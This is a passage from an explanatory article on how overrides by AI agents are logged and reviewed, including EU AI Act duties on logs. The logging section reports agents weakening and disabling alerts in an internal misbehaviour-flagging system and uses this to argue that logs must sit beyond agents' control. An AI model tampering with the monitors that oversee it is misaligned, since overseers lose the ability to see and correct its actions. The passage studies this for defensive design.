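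Requiring agreement would stop more bad actions but also more good ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 5 percent of 10,000 sound overrides, people would need almost 17 hours to read the 500 false alarms. That is far less than the 333 hours needed to read all 10,000, but the people reading them could develop alert fatigue of their own.

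### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal system for flagging misbehaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). An override log is therefore trustworthy only if the agent can't change the log or the system that writes it.

A separate system should record each warning and action, using an account that the agent can't access. The agent can state its reason, but it shouldn't control whether the entry exists. It also shouldn't be able to change the alert settings or the rules for selecting entries for review. Otherwise, a reviewer could read every entry and still miss the most important overrides.

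### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed legal duties on such logs, but these cover only "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Software that screens job applicants normally qualifies, while an agent that writes code for an online shop generally doesn't. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it:

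| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Must someone read the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record relevant events automatically | No |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it | No |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Not explicitly |
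| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Not explicitly |

None of these duties refers specifically to overrides by agents. An override would belong in the log if it helped to identify a risk or monitor the system, and overrides of safety warnings usually would help with one or the other.

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

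Article 26 comes closest to requiring deployers to review the logs, because it requires them to monitor the system, which is hard to do without looking at what the system did. But a deployer might argue that a dashboard of error rates is enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that deployers have more than an organisation chart to prove human oversight, such as evidence of a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority and what triggers an intervention. Following this recommendation would make review more likely, but it isn't part of the law.

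The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans under Article 72 by 2 September 2027. These could specify how providers should examine logs.

Regulators may read the logs themselves. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to retain data and its inspectors copy records. The systems covered by these powers include many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An inspection could deter a company from ignoring its logs, but it would probably come long after any particular override.

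The Act does require a form of sign-off for one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other high-risk systems, a company could store every override for six months without opening the log and still meet the retention rule, though it might struggle to show that it had monitored the system.
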